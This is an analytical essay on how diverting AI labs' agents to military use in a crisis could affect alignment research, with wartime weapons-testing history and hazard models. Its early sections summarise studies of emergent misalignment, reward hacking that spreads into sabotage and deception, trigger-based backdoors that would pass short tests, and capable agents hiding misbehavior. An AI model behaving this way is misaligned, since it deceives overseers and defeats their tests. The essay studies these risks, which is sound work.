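A government might also want a version trained specifically for attack or deception, beyond the models that already refuse less. Such training can change a model's behavior outside the work it is meant for. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user. When they then asked it a set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including the view that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because the broader behavior emerged from narrow training.

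A variation on the experiment makes the result less alarming for military use. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write it without the wider change. The code was much the same as in the original experiment, but the request made it legitimate. Training on authorized attacks, with the authorization stated in each example, may resemble this version more than the original.

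CNAS describes a similar result from Anthropic's research on reward hacking. Models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became more likely to sabotage and deceive elsewhere. When the researchers told the models during training that the cheating was acceptable, it no longer led to broader misbehavior. Both results suggest that the context in which a model learns harmful acts matters as much as the acts themselves.

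The evidence has other limits. Betley and colleagues mostly measured models' written answers to questions, which are a poor guide to what an agent would do on a military network. They chose questions that brought out the effect, and they trained on a small, uniform set of examples, whereas a laboratory would normally mix in a lot of ordinary training. GPT-4o is also several generations old. The experiment shows that the effects of narrow training can spread, but it can't be used to estimate how often a military version would misbehave.

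Time pressure makes the experiment more relevant. A hurried team could remove a model's refusals by training it to obey harmful requests, without explaining who may ask or why, and would then have little time to look for side effects. In the Anthropic research, standard safety training produced models that looked aligned on prompts similar to the training material but stayed misaligned on other tasks. Such a model would pass a short test made up of familiar prompts. A version that Betley and colleagues trained, which gave misaligned answers only when a trigger appeared, would probably pass too.

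### Weapons rushed into earlier wars

A country may accept a more dangerous weapon to get it sooner, as the United States did with the B-29 bomber. The US Army ordered hundreds of B-29s before the first one flew in September 1942. The engines tended to overheat and catch fire, and in February 1943 a fire brought down the second prototype, killing all 11 people aboard and 21 on the ground. Production went ahead, and in early 1944 mechanics in Kansas were still modifying finished aircraft to make them ready to go overseas. On the first combat mission, in June 1944, the Army lost five B-29s, none of them to enemy fire.

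The B-29 nonetheless became an effective bomber, and Army leaders could reasonably say that a year's delay would have led to more deaths than the accidents did. Its faults were also easy to see, as when an engine caught fire. An AI agent that copies a password or misreports an attack may leave no visible sign, so its faults would take longer to correct through use in the field.

The atomic bombs are a better guide to when a test can be skipped. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the complete weapon first. The bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, and its designers understood the physics well enough to be confident after testing the parts. A full test would also have used up most of their enriched uranium. The plutonium bomb had to compress its core evenly with precisely timed explosives. Its designers were much less sure this would work, so they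 tested a complete device in New Mexico in July 1945.

The United States used the uranium bomb without a full test because its designers were confident in the theory and a test would have used up scarce uranium. Neither reason applies to an AI model. No theory can predict a model's behavior from its parts, and a model can be copied, so a test doesn't use it up. A new model is closer to the plutonium bomb, which its builders took the time to test in full even in the last weeks of a world war.

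During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and that nobody had fixed it. More testing would therefore have added little. The same could happen with a research model if a laboratory's testers reported a fault and the officials waiting for the model decided the fault was acceptable.

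Defenders of military AI can reply that armed forces have better reasons than anyone to test. An unreliable weapon can kill the people using it, and officers have to answer for the deaths. Armed forces also have long experience with managing risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point to MIL-STD-882, a US military standard under which engineers must eliminate hazards where possible, minimize the rest, and judge the remaining risk against set limits. They trace modern risk analysis to engineers such as Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the uranium bomb and developed his methods during the nuclear arms race. Careful testing can therefore survive an arms race, and the nuclear arms race helped to create it.

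There is also a strategic argument for caution. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country's advantage from AI depends on what remains after subtracting the losses from accidents, so a country that adopts AI later but handles the risks better could overtake one that rushed. This is persuasive for a rivalry that lasts decades. But in a six-month war, a government could lose before it saw the benefits of caution, or at least believe that it would.

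The military's experience is also less useful for neural networks than for missiles. CNAS notes that engineers can trace the rules in conventional software to check what it will do, but can't do the same with the trillions of learned numbers in a neural network. Khlaaf and Myers West worry that enthusiasm for an AI race is already weakening the old standards. In their view, AI developers have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to elected governments. Longer testing measures the failure rate more accurately, but without an agreed limit, a commander can't know whether that rate is low enough.

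How carefully an armed force tests a model will probably depend on who is harmed when it fails. Soldiers standing next to an automated gun will insist on thorough tests. An agent that attacks computers thousands of miles away is more likely to harm a hospital, a software company or a neutral government first, and none of them can demand tests before the agent is running.

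## Whether delayed alignment work can be made up

A laboratory that lends its agents to the military for three months does less alignment research during those months. Premise 5 of the diversion argument is that the laboratory could not make up the loss in time. A good argument against this premise is that a year later the laboratory would probably have more and better agents doing alignment research than the ones it lent.

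### Labor now and labor later

Suppose the useful alignment work that agents can do doubles every four months, through better models and more chips. If agents work at a rate of 1 at the start of a two-year alignment window, they work at a rate of 2^(t/4) after t months and 64 at the end. The total work between month a and month b is proportional to 2^(b/4) − 2^(a/4), so a three-month gap costs

at the start: (2^(3/4) − 1) / (2^6 − 1) = 0.68/63 = 1.1 percent

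at the end: (2^6 − 2^(21/4)) / (2^6 − 1) = 25.9/63 = 41 percent

After one year, agents could do the first three months' work in about two weeks, and by the end of the window, in less than two days. That time would have to come out of other alignment work, but the loss would be small.

The loss depends heavily on how fast the work grows. This table shows the share of two years' alignment work that would be lost if every agent left for three months. Diverting half of them would halve the loss.

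| Useful work doubles every | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| 6 months | 2.8% | 31.2% |
| 4 months | 1.1% | 41.2% |

The four-month figure is an assumption. It is close to the doubling time METR's results imply for the length of software tasks models can complete, but a model that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily do twice as much useful research.

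The calculation also assumes that the crisis doesn't slow growth. If chip deliveries and capability research both stopped for three months, agents would be three months behind for the rest of the window, and even a gap at the start would reduce the alignment work done by the original closing date by 41 percent. But dangerous systems would be delayed too. If the window closes when AI reaches a certain capability, it would stay open three months longer, and no alignment work would be lost unless a rival laboratory had kept working. Premise 5 is therefore most plausible when a crisis interrupts alignment research while capability research continues somewhere.

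### Steps that have to happen in order

Extra agents can't always shorten a series of experiments. Suppose each experiment takes three months, and researchers need its result to design the next. They can finish eight in two years, or seven if a crisis interrupts the work for three months. Adding a huge number of agents in the final month would not recover the eighth, so the loss is again 12.5 percent.

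Because their labor is cheap, agents could partly make up for a delay by preparing for every likely result and running the next experiments before the current one ends. If each experiment has two possible results, covering three steps at once takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 experiments instead of three, which uses more than twice the compute. This works only if researchers can list the possible results in advance, because an unexpected result would force them to start over.

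Much of the alignment work that agents do now has no long steps. The trials in the August study by Chen and colleagues took about half an hour each, so agents could quickly make up delayed work of that kind. Finding out whether a repair survives months of further training would take much longer.

Human review is harder to speed up because the number of qualified reviewers won't double every four months. If they can check only so many results a week, a later tenfold increase in the agents' output will mostly lengthen the queue. But a crisis that diverted only agents might do less damage than it seems. Unless the government called up the reviewers as well, they could use the time to work through their backlog.

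### Whether people could trust the later agents

Some of the later agents' work may be unusable, although the optimistic argument is based on counting all of it at full value. A more capable agent can make mistakes that are harder to find and may be better at hiding misbehavior, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggested. Researchers would need better methods for checking such agents, and a crisis could interrupt the early work on those methods.

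Nobody has measured how the usable share of agents' work changes over time, but the table shows how much a decline would matter. If the share halved every year while total output doubled every four months, usable output would double every six months. A gap at the start would then remove 2.8 percent of usable output instead of 1.1 percent. If the share halved every four months, usable output would not grow at all, and the loss would be 12.5 percent.

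There are also good reasons to expect later research to be more useful. Gan cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who argues that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with those of a few years earlier. Later researchers can also study the dangerous systems themselves, whereas some of what researchers learn from today's models will be out of date by then. And a laboratory that doesn't trust its newest agents can run many copies of an older one it has tested thoroughly.

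### Early knowledge protects every later step

Even if later agents could do the missing work in days, the laboratory would have run its systems without the results until then. Gan's model of compute allocation quantifies the effect of this delay using the hazard, which is the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard in every later month by the same proportion. A discovery in month 2 of the 18-month takeoff period therefore lowers the hazard for the remaining 16 months, while the same discovery in month 17 lowers it for only one.

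Gan concludes that the ratio of compute for safety research to compute for serving customers should be highest at the start. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. Customers also lose less by giving up chips early on, when there are fewer chips and the models are worse.

Gan compares policies that reduce service to customers by the same amount and leave capability research at full speed. Without extra safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Giving safety research a constant 14.8 percent of compute lowers it to 57.7 percent, and the best front-loaded policy lowers it to 51.0 percent. A much simpler policy does nearly as well, at 52.1 percent. It gives safety research 25.8 percent of compute for roughly the first year and 5 percent after that.

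The 75 percent starting risk is a judgment from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and nobody has measured it. If the risk starts at 25 percent instead, the best front-loaded policy lowers it to about 14 percent.

These numbers also allow a rough estimate of what a crisis would cost. Suppose safety research loses all its compute for the first three months. Half of the usual learning continues without dedicated compute in Gan's model, so the laboratory loses a month and a half of learning. Gan's fitted rate of learning is 0.086 a month, so the later hazard rises by a factor of

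e^(0.086 × 1.5) ≈ 1.14

A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. Multiplying that by 1.14 gives 1.58, which raises the chance to 1 − e^(−1.58), or about 79 percent. If the gap falls in the last three months instead, the chance rises to only about 77 percent, because less danger remains that the missing knowledge could have reduced.

Catching up is also slow in this model. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, so recovering a month and a half of learning would take just over seven months. If the share were quadrupled to 20 percent, recovery would take three months.

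In Gan's model, an early gap is therefore worse than a late one, while the labor calculation gives the opposite result. The results differ mainly because Gan assumes that learning depends on the share of compute devoted to safety, not the amount. Under that assumption, three months of safety research in the second year produce no more learning than three months in the first, even though the laboratory has several times as many chips by then.

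The case for front-loading also assumes that danger ends with the takeoff period and that a given amount of customer service is equally valuable whenever customers receive it. The main version of the model also assumes that knowledge never goes out of date. Waiting could be better if improvements in AI raised the productivity of safety research more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff period, though exceeding that threshold doesn't guarantee it. A doubling every four months would raise productivity about 23-fold in 18 months, so someone who expects such rapid growth has good reason to doubt front-loading for much of the period. The case for front-loading still holds near the end, when new knowledge has little danger left to reduce.

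I think the labor calculation is the better guide for faults that agents can find and fix with many short tests, and Gan's is better for knowledge that a laboratory needs before it can safely take the next step.

A laboratory could also make up lost work by delaying capability research after the crisis. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines a policy that first puts all compute into safety research and then resumes development on its original schedule, shifted later. Because compute grows in the meantime, development then takes a smaller share of it. If chips double every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late can match its full-speed progress with one eighth of its compute instead of half, which leaves more for safety.

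This is probably the most reliable way to make up the lost alignment work, but it needs a government that will tolerate the delay. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country halted. Just after a confrontation with that rival, officials may be unwilling to give up even three months of that lead. Better research afterward also can't undo risks the laboratory took during the crisis, including any breach of a monthly risk limit.

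### What happened after 1945

The American government dissolved its wartime research agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), at the end of 1947, but much of its work continued at other agencies. Many of the remaining contracts passed to the Office of Naval Research, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health (Gross and Sampat, *America, Jump-Started*, 2023).

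Basic research, which OSRD had set aside, took longer to get its own agency. Vannevar Bush proposed one in 1945, but Senator Harley Kilgore wanted one that would spread money more widely and keep patents in public ownership. President Truman insisted on appointing its director. Congress didn't create the National Science Foundation until 1950, and its budget was small at first. Military research dominated federal research spending in the decades after the war.

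Gross and Sampat also measured how long wartime priorities affected American invention. They collected records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts, held by 461 contractors, and matched the resulting patents to the wider US patent record. They divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded, then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with higher and lower shares.

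Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends before 1940 but diverged after the war. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20 percent more patenting by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970, relative to prewar levels. Patenting grew far more in a few clusters, including some in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Radiation Laboratory had worked on radar. Communications patents there rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to about their prewar level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

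Continued government funding doesn't seem to explain the growth, because the results did not change when Gross and Sampat accounted for the share of postwar patents that the government funded. Patents that built directly on OSRD inventions didn't explain it either. New firms started in these clusters and existing firms moved in, so the growth came to sustain itself. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat 2020), the working-paper version, also compared countries. In the fields where OSRD's share had been largest, American patenting had grown over 50 percent more than foreign patenting by 1970.

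OSRD may have chosen places and technologies that were about to grow anyway. The similar trends before the war make this less likely but can't rule it out. Some of the growth may also have come from inventors leaving other clusters, and the whole effect came from counties already among the top 5 percent for patents. Patents are a poor measure of the basic research the war interrupted.

For alignment research, the timing of the effect may matter more than its size. The fall in Middlesex patents after the war suggests that much of the wartime surge was temporary, and the lasting growth sped up only in the 1950s. If alignment work has to be done within two years, a similar effect could come too late. The transfer of contracts happened much sooner and is the better warning about what might follow an AI crisis.

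Wartime priorities that persist could also help alignment research. If a crisis led the military to fund methods for checking what agents do, that work could attract companies and researchers who stayed in the field afterward, much as radar attracted people to electronics.

### What would return, and what might not

The laboratory could restore its agents' old instructions within minutes of a crisis ending. It could also resume saved training runs and reassign any chips in its own data centers. Chips it had moved to a secure government building would be harder to recover, and officials who had built their work around the agents might resist losing them. The Pentagon took 220 days to stop using Claude even though it wanted to stop.

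Secrecy could last much longer than the crisis. A model trained on classified data would probably have to stay on classified networks, along with anything the agents had learned there about their own faults. The agents' supervisors could return to the laboratory but might not be allowed to tell colleagues what had gone wrong. Alignment researchers might then spend months rediscovering a fault the military already knew about.

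A laboratory might also come to depend on military contracts. It would hire staff and buy chips to fulfill them, so ending the work would mean layoffs or unused capacity, and managers would have reason to look for another military project. A laboratory with many other customers could refuse such work more easily, as Anthropic's experience suggests.

Engineers can switch a safety filter back on as quickly as they switched it off, and they can return to an earlier version of a model that still has its refusals. Rules are harder to restore. Officials who have waived a testing requirement for a year without a visible accident will ask why they should bring it back. The September ruling against Anthropic, which lets the Pentagon treat a model's trained refusals as a supply-chain risk, could also outlast any crisis.

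Lost researchers might take the longest to replace. Alignment researchers who resigned over military work, or whom the government excluded because they lacked a clearance, may have taken other jobs. New researchers need time to learn which results to believe and which experiments have already failed. Some people would also choose to stay in military work, as some scientists who moved to OSRD's central laboratories stayed there after the war.

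### A short crisis and a lasting rivalry

A short crisis early in the window would do the least lasting harm. If useful work doubles every four months, losing every alignment agent for the first three months reduces the two-year total by 1.1 percent. Losing a tenth of them for the whole two years reduces it by 10 percent, about nine times as much. Rapid growth doesn't shrink the second loss, because the military also takes a tenth of the later, more productive agents.

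A crisis that led to a lasting rivalry could therefore do much more damage after it ended than while it lasted. The government would have no obvious date for returning the agents, and each side could point to the other's military agents as a reason to keep its own. Secrecy, contracts and weaker safeguards would also have time to become normal. But a long rivalry also gives a government time to build its own data centers and train its own staff. If it did, it could return the laboratory's agents before the rivalry ended.

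A short crisis is more dangerous if it comes late in the alignment window, and it may well come then. Governments may be most willing to risk a confrontation when they think a rival is about to build a decisive AI system, which is also when the window may be about to close. A crisis at that point could lead both sides to slow down, which would keep the window open longer. If they didn't, three months without alignment agents could mean losing about two fifths of the alignment work, with no time left for better agents to make it up.
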